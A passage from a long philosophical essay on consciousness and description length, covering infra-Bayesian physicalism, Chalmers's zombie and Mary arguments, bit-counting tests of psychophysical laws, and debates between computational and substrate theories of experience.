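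Most people would want to prevent a life of pure torment, and many would say some lives are worse than no life at all. The original theory can't directly represent either preference. About a year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet", though the theory was still her best guess about how an agent could reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

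Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) presents new definitions that remove the requirement, which Ogren describes as the biggest limitation of the earlier version. Under the new definitions, an agent can count some computations as bad. Whoever specifies the agent's goals must still decide which computations are good or bad.

### What each theory assumes

| | Müller | Kosoy and Appel |
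|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One observer's state | A world described from outside |
| Link to percepts | The world is a simple process that would produce the observer's record | The world runs the agent's program on its percepts |
| Main assumption | M gives the actual chances of the next state | A general test can identify which computations physics runs |
| If the agent's computer stops for good | The observer moves to another state | The agent's program receives no further input |
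| Left unexplained | Forgetting, and why the world has so much structure | Why there is a lawful world at all |

The two theories also treat the choice of prior differently. Müller can restrict himself to results that hold for every reference machine, but Kosoy and Appel can't, because their agent has to act and so needs definite weights for its hypotheses.

The theories differ in practice over switching off a closed simulation of someone suffering. In Müller's theory, this makes essentially no difference to the person inside. In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, it could change which computations run, but the agent was not allowed to want that change. Ogren's revision allows the agent to want it.

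Neither theory explains why there is any experience. Müller's postulate applies to all bit strings, but he expects only a tiny fraction of them to describe anything conscious. Ogren describes infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal version of a computationalist view, in which something exists if the universe runs a certain computation in any way. The bridge transform only determines which computations are running, so it provides no argument that running the right one is enough for experience.

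## Testing the claim that physics leaves experience out, 1996 to 2024

David Chalmers argues that even a complete physics wouldn't settle which systems have experiences, so a full description of the world has to add something to physics. Any addition has a length in bits, which suggests a way to test the claim.

### Zombies, Mary and psychophysical laws

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses "experience" to mean what it is like to feel a sharp pain or see a vivid green. The problems he calls easy include how a brain tells stimuli apart, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. Solving one of these requires finding a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why these processes come with experience. Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function, meaning how things are arranged and what they cause, and that this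 is not enough to explain experience.

Chalmers's best-known argument uses *zombies*. A zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious person but has no experience. It complains of toothache just as the person does, because the same atoms obey the same laws. Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine a whole world of zombies, and that such a world is therefore possible in the widest sense, though he doesn't think zombies actually exist. He concludes that the physical facts don't fix the facts about experience, a position called dualism about experience. He also considers *inverts*, physical copies whose experiences differ from the original's. An invert might see green where the original sees red.

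Frank Jackson published another argument in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes his story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything physical about colour vision. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw colours. But she already had all the physical information, so he concluded that some information is not physical.

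Most specialists reject at least one step. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Zombies Redacted* (2016) gives figures from a 2009 survey of 191 philosophers of mind. About 18 per cent thought zombies were possible, 48 per cent thought them conceivable but impossible, and 25 per cent thought them inconceivable.

If Chalmers is right, there must be *psychophysical laws*, which link physical states to experiences and don't follow from physics. In the manuscript of *The Conscious Mind*, published in 1996, Chalmers (1995) treats experience as a natural phenomenon with its own laws. He doesn't dispute that every physical event has a physical explanation.

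### Counting the bits

To test an addition to physics, write the data as a string of bits and calculate a total for each hypothesis:

total = length of the hypothesis + log₂(1/P)

The second term is the prediction loss, where P is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. An addition to physics lowers the total only if it reduces this loss by more than its own length.

Nobody has written a psychophysical law as a program, so the lengths below are made up.

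### If experience changes behaviour

Descartes thought that the mind acts on the body. Suppose that physics can predict the firing of a certain neuron no better than a coin toss can. Someone then proposes a 200-bit law that calculates a person's experience from the state of their brain and uses that experience to predict whether the neuron will fire. Suppose also that this law is right 90 per cent of the time.

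Without the law, each event takes 1 bit to encode. With the law, a correctly predicted event takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and a wrongly predicted one takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, so the law saves 0.53 bits per event and offsets its own 200-bit length after about 377 events. After 100 events, the law and the encoded events together are still 147 bits longer than the encoding without the law, and after 1,000 they are 331 bits shorter. A 200-bit law that was right only 60 per cent of the time would need about 6,900 events to offset its length.

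Ordinary experiments can therefore test this kind of dualism. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness acts on the brain through quantum events, and predicted that neurons would protect large-scale quantum states for long enough to make this work. In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky (2008) praises them for risking refutation by experiment, although he considers their hypothesis hopeless and writes that the evidence up to then was going against them.

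But a law that passed the test might not be about experience. The program for the 200-bit law takes in a brain state and returns a probability of firing, and "experience" is just a label for a quantity it calculates along the way. A physicist could call the same quantity a new force. By Chalmers's standard, the law would describe only structure and function, so one could imagine zombies that obeyed it too. The test could therefore show that known physics is incomplete without showing that the missing part is experience.

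### If experience changes nothing

Under epiphenomenalism, physics alone determines every movement, spoken word and brain scan, so adding a psychophysical law does not change the probability of any public record. If the law takes 300 bits to state, then under the universal prior physics with the law is 2^300 times less probable than physics alone, and no public record can change that ratio.

A true law would also have faced odds of 2³⁰⁰ to one against it, because the whole penalty comes from the preference for short programs. The two hypotheses make the same forecasts, so the data can't favor either one, and the convergence theorem can't justify the preference.

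The preference may still be reasonable. Yudkowsky imagines that aliens have left a box in your living room that has no effect on anything, including light. Hardly anyone would add such a box to their picture of the world. A dualist will reply that nobody has ever encountered the box, whereas everyone encounters their own experience directly. That reply relies on a kind of data that a public record doesn't contain.

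Shulman compared Chalmers's laws to the code that reads a robot's camera frames out of a simulated universe. Both take physical states as input and return something the laws of physics don't include. If every predictor needs such code, one might think that physics does leave something out.

However, a program that predicts a thermometer's readings also needs this kind of code, whether or not dualism is true, so the need for it is not evidence for or against dualism. In addition, the code for a camera returns voltages that are already part of the simulated world, so it selects a physical fact without adding one, whereas a psychophysical law is supposed to return something that no selection of physical facts would include.

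### Does a link that follows from physics cost anything?

In December 2024, readers of McLean's *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* disagreed about whether the link between physics and experience should add to a program's length. One commenter wanted to use a person's own experience as the data for Solomonoff induction, which would produce a model of the external world plus "bridging laws" that describe how the person experiences it. Another replied that these laws might follow logically from the description of the world, in which case they would be implicit and wouldn't make the program longer.

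The Game of Life has many implicit facts of this kind. Its rules don't mention gliders, but gliders follow from them without an added law. If experience follows from physics in the same way, a zombie world is as impossible as a grid that has the same rules and starting pattern as one with gliders but never produces any. The second commenter added that someone who thought experience was an illusion would arrive at the same program and disagree only about what it implies.

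Part of this dispute arises because describing the world and outputting a particular fact about it can require different amounts of code. A simulation of a gas implies the gas's temperature, so the temperature adds nothing to a description of the gas. But a program that has to print the temperature needs a few more lines to average the energy of the molecules. Likewise, if the link to experience is implicit in the physics, it would add nothing to a description of the world, but a program that had to output a record of the experience would still need code to extract it. Both commenters' predictors could therefore contain the same code, and the commenters would still disagree about whether that code represents an extra law of nature or only carries out a calculation.

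Description length doesn't settle whether physics implies the link between physical states and experience. If physics takes 16,000 bits and a separate psychophysical law takes 300, a theory in which physics implies the link is 300 bits shorter. But the same reasoning would show that quarks follow logically from gravity, since a theory in which they did would be shorter than one that had to describe both. The comparison leaves out the probability that physics has this unnoticed consequence. If there are 2³⁰⁰ equally plausible links, the chance that physics happens to imply the right one is at most about 2⁻³⁰⁰, which cancels the 300-bit advantage.

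Materialists therefore need some other reason to think the implication likely. Yudkowsky appeals to experience with earlier mysteries, which he says turned out to have explanations within physics "the last three thousand times". Chalmers can answer that those were all problems about structure and function, so solving them is little evidence about the one problem that isn't. He also points out in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* that the zombie argument is only one of several arguments that experience doesn't follow from physics, so refuting it would not refute the others.

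### Other people's experience

Solomonoff induction counts against extreme solipsism, the view that there is no external world, even when the data are one person's own experiences. It does so once the record of those experiences is long enough for physics to describe it more briefly than a list would.

A milder solipsist accepts the external world but thinks that nobody else in it has experiences. One commenter on McLean's post argued that this hypothesis must be longer, because it has to treat one brain as an exception. The commenter who had proposed starting from one's own experience replied that the data don't require the bridging laws to cover other brains, or to exclude them.

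The bit count supports the reply. To predict one person's experiences, a program needs 16,000 bits for physics, 300 for the link, and 111, by Hutter's estimate, for a pointer to that person's brain, a total of 16,411 bits. A program based on "everyone has experiences, and these are mine" needs all three parts, and so does one based on "only the brain at this place has experiences". The exception that was supposed to make the second program longer is the pointer the first already contains, and the two programs could be identical. If the link follows logically from physics, however, it covers every similar brain, and the mild solipsist is wrong.

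The same commenter suggested calling whatever we infer about other people from their behaviour and anatomy "schmonscious", and basing our moral concern on that. We could then make moral decisions without settling whether other people have experiences, though most people who comfort a friend in pain believe that the friend feels something.

### A machine in Mary's room

In Stuart Armstrong's *mAIry's room*, which grew out of a conversation with Laurent Orseau, an AI takes Mary's place. Armstrong starts with two copies of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, each of which sees both agents' rewards. However much an agent knows about the other's reward, knowing about it is different from receiving it. The other's reward is only information to the agent, which would give up all knowledge of it for the slightest increase in its own expected reward.

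Armstrong's "mAIry", a neural network that has never received a picture of anything purple, is closer to Jackson's story. It knows its own design, so it can predict that the first purple picture will push a certain node above its threshold and change many of the network's connections. But unless it can edit itself, it can't make those changes just by thinking about them. When it sees a purple flower, the node activates, the connections change and the machine has its equivalent of Mary's "wow".

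Mary and mAIry both predicted the "wow" from physics alone. The physical hypothesis gave it a probability close to 1, so its loss was close to zero and a non-physical addition could barely reduce it. Armstrong concludes that the "wow" is not evidence against physicalism, unless we also want to say that mAIry is non-physical. This seems right about the reaction, but Jackson's argument was about what Mary learns. A dualist can say that mAIry either feels nothing or learns a non-physical fact, as Mary does.

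Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but deny that it is a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still think he himself is in Venice. When he remembers who he is, he learns no new fact about where anyone is. In terms of the three-part hypothesis, he already had the physics right and has now found the pointer.

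The encyclopedia also describes a variation by Martine Nida-Rümelin, in which a woman called Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with coloured chairs and abstract paintings. She still hasn't seen the sky when someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which of these colours other people see in the sky on a clear day. If the four answers are equally likely, she lacks two bits of information.

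She could try to find them without going outside. She knows what happens in people's brains when they look at the sky, so she could scan her own brain as she looks at each slide and choose the slide that produces a matching state. This works if the same brain state always comes with the same experience. A materialist who thinks experiences are brain states can assume this, and Chalmers can derive it from a psychophysical law, so they would give her the same answer.

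### What people say about their experiences

Chalmers and Yudkowsky agree that people have experiences, as *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* notes in its summary of their dispute. People also talk about their experiences, and what they say is public data. Yudkowsky begins his argument against epiphenomenalism by asking what causes this talk.

When a philosopher types "consciousness", one can trace the keystrokes back through the muscles, the nerves and the motor cortex to an inner monologue in the brain. Every step is physical, and the same steps occur in the philosopher's zombie twin. Chalmers accepts this. He writes that his own twin would spend absurd amounts of time at a computer writing about consciousness, and that whatever explains the twin's claims also explains his own.

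If epiphenomenalism is true, a book about consciousness is equally probable whether or not its author is conscious, so the book is no evidence that the author is. Other explanations for a report also affect its value as evidence, as in Mrs Stewart's case. Yudkowsky thinks an unconscious AI trained on conversations about consciousness among a thousand amateurs could sound about as sensible as most people do, but only because conscious people had produced the conversations.

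He then compares what each theory has to assume. Descartes assumes an unknown mental substance that makes us talk about consciousness. A materialist assumes that consciousness is something physical that makes us talk about it. An epiphenomenalist has to assume an experience, a separate physical cause for the talk, and a match between the two.

Matching experiences to reports could require a lot of information. If a law paired twenty kinds of experience with twenty kinds of report at random, only one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings would make every report correct, so specifying that one would take about 61 bits. Chalmers (2002), in *Philosophy of mind*, concedes that for an epiphenomenalist the match seems to be "something of a lucky coincidence".

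The philosopher Richard Chappell defended the dualist position by saying that a law of nature guarantees the match, which makes it no more miraculous than the constants of physics. Yudkowsky's *Zombie Responses* answers that this law is itself the unexplained addition. Both points hold when the match is measured in bits. A law that listed all twenty pairs would need the 61 bits, but a general law might need far fewer. Chalmers proposes general laws under which experience and cognition fit together systematically. Such a law removes most of the coincidence, but specifying the law still takes some bits.

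Chalmers also denies that beliefs about experience depend on evidence of this sort. He holds that *having* a red experience justifies the belief that one is having it. His twin has no such experience, so the twin's belief is unjustified even though the two brains are identical. Yudkowsky objects that Chalmers's brain wrote his book. He imagines an AI that inspects its own reasoning and finds a step that would write "I have an inner experience that affects nothing" into its memory whether or not this was true. A well-designed AI would delete that step as unreliable. The objection doesn't show that epiphenomenalism is false, but it is hard to escape for anyone who defends the view in print, because whatever justifies the belief has no influence on what they write.

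Yudkowsky goes further and argues that zombies are impossible. He uses "consciousness" for whatever makes him say that he is conscious. On this definition, a zombie world contains consciousness, because it contains all the causes of his saying so. Dualists can reject the definition, since they use the word for the felt quality itself, regardless of what causes people to talk about it.

In reply to Yudkowsky's posts, Chalmers said he believes zombies are possible but doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. He leaves open two other views. On the first, experience acts on the physical world, and the 200-bit law shows how to test that. The second is *Russellian monism*, on which physics describes only what matter does, and experience, or something closely related to it, is what matter is in itself. Experience then helps cause what people say about it, so the 61-bit coincidence doesn't arise in the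 same way. But Russellian monism predicts the same public records as ordinary physics, so no such record can be evidence for it.

### Choosing what to encode

Counting bits requires first deciding what the data are. For a law with no physical effects, this decision largely determines the result.

| Data | Result for a psychophysical law without physical effects |
|---|---|
| Public records, such as speech, brain scans and camera frames | It loses by its full length, because physics predicts the records equally well without it |
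| One person's experiences, written as symbols | Some link between physics and the symbols pays for itself once the record is long enough |

Suppose someone records which of sixteen colours they are seeing at each of 10,000 moments. A plain list takes 40,000 bits. If the 16,411-bit program with physics, a link and a pointer predicts every entry, it is more than 23,000 bits shorter than the list, which far exceeds the 300 bits the link adds.

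This result doesn't show that we need psychophysical laws. The link that justified its extra bits connects brain states to recorded symbols, and a materialist needs that link as much as a dualist does. The symbol for red might be 0110, which has nothing red about it. The person's zombie twin would produce the same list, and so could someone who had seen green in place of red since birth and learned to call it "red".

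A materialist might say that the symbols leave nothing out, since the differences between experiences are all there is to record. A dualist will say that the encoding, like physics, leaves out the experience itself. Counting bits can't settle this, because it starts only after someone has encoded the experience. It can be used to test whether a law about experience improves predictions of what neurons and people do, which would matter a great deal to Descartes or Penrose. If the law doesn't improve them, none of the epiphenomenalists' predictions fail, and they only have to justify the extra length of their theory.

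## Physical against computational theories of experience, 2025 and 2026

Both materialists and dualists need some link between brain states and a record of experience. Candidates include computationalism and substrate theories. *Computationalism* is the view that what a system experiences depends only on which computations it carries out. It implies that a perfect simulation of a brain on a digital computer would have the same experiences as the brain. A *substrate theory* identifies experience with a particular physical process. For example, Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, discusses the proposal that experiences are identical with certain electromagnetic patterns in the brain.

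In November 2025, Abram Demski reconstructed an argument from a talk by a blogger called cube_flipper. Demski's *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), where SI stands for Solomonoff induction, turns a tool that many computationalists trust against computationalism. The argument has five premises:

1. People should believe whatever Solomonoff induction would believe.
2. A model that predicts someone's experiences consists of physics, a bridge and a pointer, and the bridge can be applied to any region of space and time to return what it is like to be that region.
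3. A computational bridge takes more bits than a substrate bridge.
4. Substrate bridges fit people's experiences at least as well as computational ones.
5. The right theory of experience is the bridge in the best model.

Both models have the same physics and pointer, so they differ only in their bridges. Suppose the substrate bridge takes 300 bits and the computational one 500. The substrate theory then starts with 2²⁰⁰ times the weight, and no data reduce this advantage, by premise 4. Given premises 1 and 5, the better model is a theory of everyone's experience. Without premise 5, someone could accept a substrate theory for themselves and computationalism for everyone else.

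### The cost of each layer

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A substrate bridge only has to locate the right pattern in the electromagnetic field, while a computational bridge must also specify what the physical states compute. In an ordinary computer, electrical components form logic gates, the gates run machine code, and the machine code runs programs written in other languages. Under computationalism the number of layers doesn't matter, so the bridge must be able to decode all of them. If each of five layers took 200 bits to describe, that would add 1,000 bits to the bridge.

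However, the experiences people have had so far came from brains rather than programs. To predict them, a computational bridge must specify how to interpret patterns of firing neurons, but it doesn't have to describe machine code. It needs those extra layers only if it must also cover simulated people. A defender of premise 3 can answer that a bridge limited to neurons is a theory about neurons rather than a form of computationalism.

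Computationalists could avoid lengthening the bridge for each layer if they had a short general definition of "this system carries out that computation". The bridge would include the definition once and apply it to any number of layers. Checking whether a system meets the definition might take extremely long, but the universal prior counts only the length of programs. Demski has a strong intuition that a simple definition exists, but acknowledges that it might be uncomputable, in which case no program could implement it. Even with a short definition, the computational bridge might still be longer than a substrate bridge, because a substrate bridge works directly on the physics.

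### When does a stone compute?

People have looked for such a definition for decades. The simplest attempt pairs a system's physical states with a program's states. The system carries out the program if, whenever it moves from one physical state to the next, the paired program states follow the program's rules.

Suppose a stone warming in the sun goes from 15.0 to 15.1, 15.2 and 15.3 degrees, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, C. If we pair 15.0 and 15.2 with A, 15.1 with B and 15.3 with C, the stone counts as carrying out the program. Under a different pairing, it counts as carrying out another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) recounts Putnam's 1988 claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state program under some pairing. John Searle argued that the rules and symbols of a program are not part of physics, since the same physical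 states allow incompatible readings. If any pairing is allowed, computationalism implies that the stone has every experience a finite program could have.

Counting the bits in the bridge rules out the stone, as it ruled out Finney's vibrating crystal, because the bridge would have to list which physical state goes with each computational state. For a computer chip, the bridge is a short rule for reading the chip's states, however long it runs. But an equally simple rule can read every state of a chess program from a log file that lists them, even though the file doesn't play chess.

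Chalmers added causal conditions to deal with cases like these. A system must go through the right states, and it must be true that it *would* have gone through other appropriate states if it had started differently or received other inputs. Moving a piece halfway through the game changes the chess program's reply, whereas altering one line of the log doesn't change the next line.

These conditions exclude stones and recordings but still leave many computations in one machine. A chip that simulates a brain is also multiplying numbers and managing its memory, and each description supports true statements about what would have happened under different conditions. A computationalist can accept that all these computations are real, but the bridge must specify which ones come with experience. Ma and Kanai describe several proposals for selecting the right level of detail from the system's own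 behaviour. One proposal selects the level at which interventions give the most information about what the system will do next, and another selects the level at which the system's parts form the most integrated whole. The proposals can select different levels in the same system.

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is another candidate, but with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses it faces a problem close to Putnam's. The philosopher Corey Maley thinks we probably need a theory of what it is for any system to compute in order to work out how brains compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), expresses doubt that such a theory is close.

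### What a substrate theory has to pay for

Substrate bridges also take bits to specify. Naming the electromagnetic field may take few, but household appliances have electromagnetic fields too. Pockett writes that the field theory had always accepted that some of the brain's patterns are not conscious, but had been unable to specify what distinguishes them. Any rule that distinguishes them makes the bridge longer. One reader of Demski's post argued that the substrate theorist must also identify the role each pattern plays in the brain, since otherwise nobody could tell which pattern is pain. The substrate bridge would then need some of the same information as the computational bridge.

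Another reader imagined a future in which people keep moving to new materials while running the same program. A substrate theory would need a new rule for each material. If each rule took 300 bits and a general computational bridge took 1,000, the bridge would be shorter than the combined rules from the fourth material onwards. But this assumes that the experiences stay the same, which substrate theorists deny. As Demski replied, they can predict that the experience changes with the material, or that people who notice no change are mistaken.

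Chalmers argues that the experiences would stay the same. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The person behaves normally throughout and still describes sunsets as vividly red. If experience depends on the original material, it must fade or disappear at some point while the person continues to report it. Chalmers finds this implausible, and concludes that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He also denies that experience follows from physics, so computationalism about which systems have experiences is compatible with dualism.

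The argument shows that if a substrate theory is true, a person could be entirely wrong about their present experience while reasoning exactly as they did when they were right. This doesn't prove the theory false, but someone who trusts people's reports of their experience will count it heavily against such theories.

The choice of data may matter more than any of these description lengths, as it did for psychophysical laws. A reader asked Demski who decides what goes into the string of bits that records an experience. Suppose a substrate theorist includes ten bits of fine detail about the brain's field at each moment, and the brain's computation doesn't determine that detail. Over 10,000 moments, a bridge that uses only the computation would have to store 100,000 extra bits, far more than any plausible difference in length between the bridges. If a computationalist leaves the detail out,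 the bridge doesn't need those bits. Recording every physical fluctuation would not be neutral either, because a theory of experience would then have to account for thermal noise.

Cube_flipper also objects that computationalism leaves too many arbitrary choices, such as whether a signal counts as 1 or 0. A person's own experience settles that choice for their own brain, but another person's brain might use the opposite code. A substrate theorist can instead claim that the same field pattern is the experience of red in everyone. This claim is bolder, but nobody can check it by directly comparing two people's experiences.

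Demski doesn't accept the argument's conclusion. Demski thinks a theory of experience has to connect each person's own perspective with the picture of the world that people share. A good simulation of a human could help build that shared picture, so in Demski's view the theory should treat computationally equivalent beings alike. Demski therefore denies premise 3, but has no specific definition of implementation and concedes that this is a reason to stay open to the alternative. Demski objects more mildly to the other premises, preferring logical induction to Solomonoff induction as a standard for limited reasoners but finding it hard to give up the preference for simple theories.

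Nobody has written either bridge as a program, so premise 3 is a guess about how long the two programs would be.

### Changing the field and keeping the computation

An experiment might make the bit count irrelevant. Surgeons would alter a volunteer's brain so that it carried out the same computation but produced a different electromagnetic field, then ask whether anything felt different. Cube_flipper expects the experience to change, and Demski expects it to stay the same.

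| The volunteer's report | Substrate theorist's explanation | Computationalist's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing changed" | The experience changed, but the volunteer's memory and speech did not register it | The experience stayed the same |
| "Something changed" | The experience changed with the field | The surgeons altered the computation by accident |

Speaking is part of what the brain computes, so if the surgeons keep the whole computation fixed, the volunteer must give the same answer as an unaltered brain would, whichever theory is true. Under both theories, the probability of hearing "nothing changed" is then close to 1, so hearing it barely shifts the odds between them. The report "something changed" would show that the surgeons had not kept the computation fixed as planned.

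The volunteer is in no better position than the surgeons, because remembering how red looked yesterday and comparing it with how red looks now are also steps in the computation. If the volunteer reasons by Solomonoff induction, the percepts enter the computation as bits that are the same before and after the operation. A difference in experience that leaves every bit unchanged can't be evidence for this reasoner. So the experiment can't count against premise 4, but only because Solomonoff induction excludes the kind of evidence cube_flipper hopes to gain from the experiment.

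Doing the experiment would also be difficult, because fields in the brain can affect neurons. Scientific American describes a study in which electric fields let pieces of brain tissue influence each other across a cut. The effect mostly disappeared when the gap reached 0.4 millimetres. Peer reviewers found the result so unusual that they made the researchers replicate it twice. The surgeons would have to cancel every such influence to keep the neurons firing as before. Chalmers's silicon chips would have to reproduce any field effects that matter for firing. If they did, a field theorist might agree that the experience survives.

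In some substrate theories, the brain's electromagnetic field is supposed to have effects. McFadden, in *The CEMI Field Theory*, proposes that consciousness is a product of this field and acts on the world. Researchers can test whether the field changes behaviour, just as they could test Descartes's view. But a computationalist could accept a positive result and count the field as part of the brain's computing machinery.

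Demski still considers the experiment important, because a good theory of experience should fit most of what people report, even if it implies that some reports are mistaken. Experiments that change both the computation and the field could at least show which brain states go with which reports.

### Does computation need an interpreter?

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, March 2026) argues against computationalism without counting bits. Lerchner holds that a physical system contains no computation until someone interprets its physics. Demski's version of the argument allows that computations are in the world and is based on how many bits it takes to find them. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not the company's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

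A transistor can settle into a stable voltage on its own, but someone has to decide to treat 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol, "1". Lerchner calls this decision *alphabetization* and whoever makes it a *mapmaker*. A mapmaker needs concepts, which Lerchner thinks come only from experience. In one example, a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how the voltages are mapped to symbols, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of stock prices, and nothing about the voltages makes one mapping more correct than the others.

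Lerchner concludes that computationalists have the order wrong. Physics produces experience, experience produces concepts, and beings with concepts then interpret some physical processes as computations. Computation therefore can't produce experience, however complicated the program. On this argument, an artificial system could have experiences, but they would come from its physical constitution, not from its program.

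Ma and Kanai accept that labels such as "melody" depend on an interpreter, but deny that causal organisation does. Someone can test the claim that one part of a device controls another by forcing the first part into a new state and seeing whether the second responds. Names for the device's voltages can't be tested in this way, because changing them changes no prediction about the device. If experience depends on causal organisation, the melody example doesn't show that experience depends on an interpreter.

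Lerchner's paper includes a response to theories of this kind. Gualtiero Piccinini had argued that a machine's own workings determine its digits, without anyone interpreting them. Lerchner replies that someone must still group the machine's continuous states into a finite alphabet, and that even calling a state a "readout" does this. Ma and Kanai grant that a scientist has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions. But these choices, unlike names, lead to predictions that can fail.

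Bishop and Nasuto defended Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026). They argue that physical facts alone don't settle where a system ends or which states count as the same, so even a computation tied to a particular mechanism depends on an observer. That may be true, but a field theorist also has to decide where one brain's field ends and which slightly different patterns count as the same experience. If such choices disqualify computations, they seem to disqualify field patterns too.

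Critics have also objected to the claim that concepts require experience. *Computation Enables Action* quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that this "risks deciding the issue by definition". The paper adds that the mapmaker is part of the brain, so mapmaking might itself be a computation. Lerchner had anticipated something like this, arguing that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism divides the continuous world into discrete states without anyone choosing how. On this view, a program that sorts pictures into clusters has found only statistical patterns, because no experience, such as that of red, holds each cluster together.

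This answer makes Lerchner's position harder to defend. If metabolism can divide up the world without an interpreter, then physical processes can do so on their own, and Lerchner needs another reason why a chip can't. The reason given, that the organism has experiences and the chip doesn't, assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

Lerchner also rejects Chalmers's neuron replacement argument, because a chip that copies a neuron's firing preserves only an outside description of it and removes the metabolism on which Lerchner thinks experience depends. Losing the metabolism would explain why the experience is gone, but not why the person still describes it. Lerchner holds that when someone says "I am in pain", the pain must help to cause the words. After the replacement, the chips would produce the same words without any pain, so the words would no longer be evidence of it.

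Lerchner doesn't specify which physical processes produce experience, and considers a full theory of consciousness unnecessary for the argument. The argument therefore provides no bridge to measure in bits. Bishop and Nasuto name a candidate, the self-organising dynamics of metabolism. But a program given only particles and fields would need a way to recognise a living cell among them, and that might take as many bits as recognising a computation.
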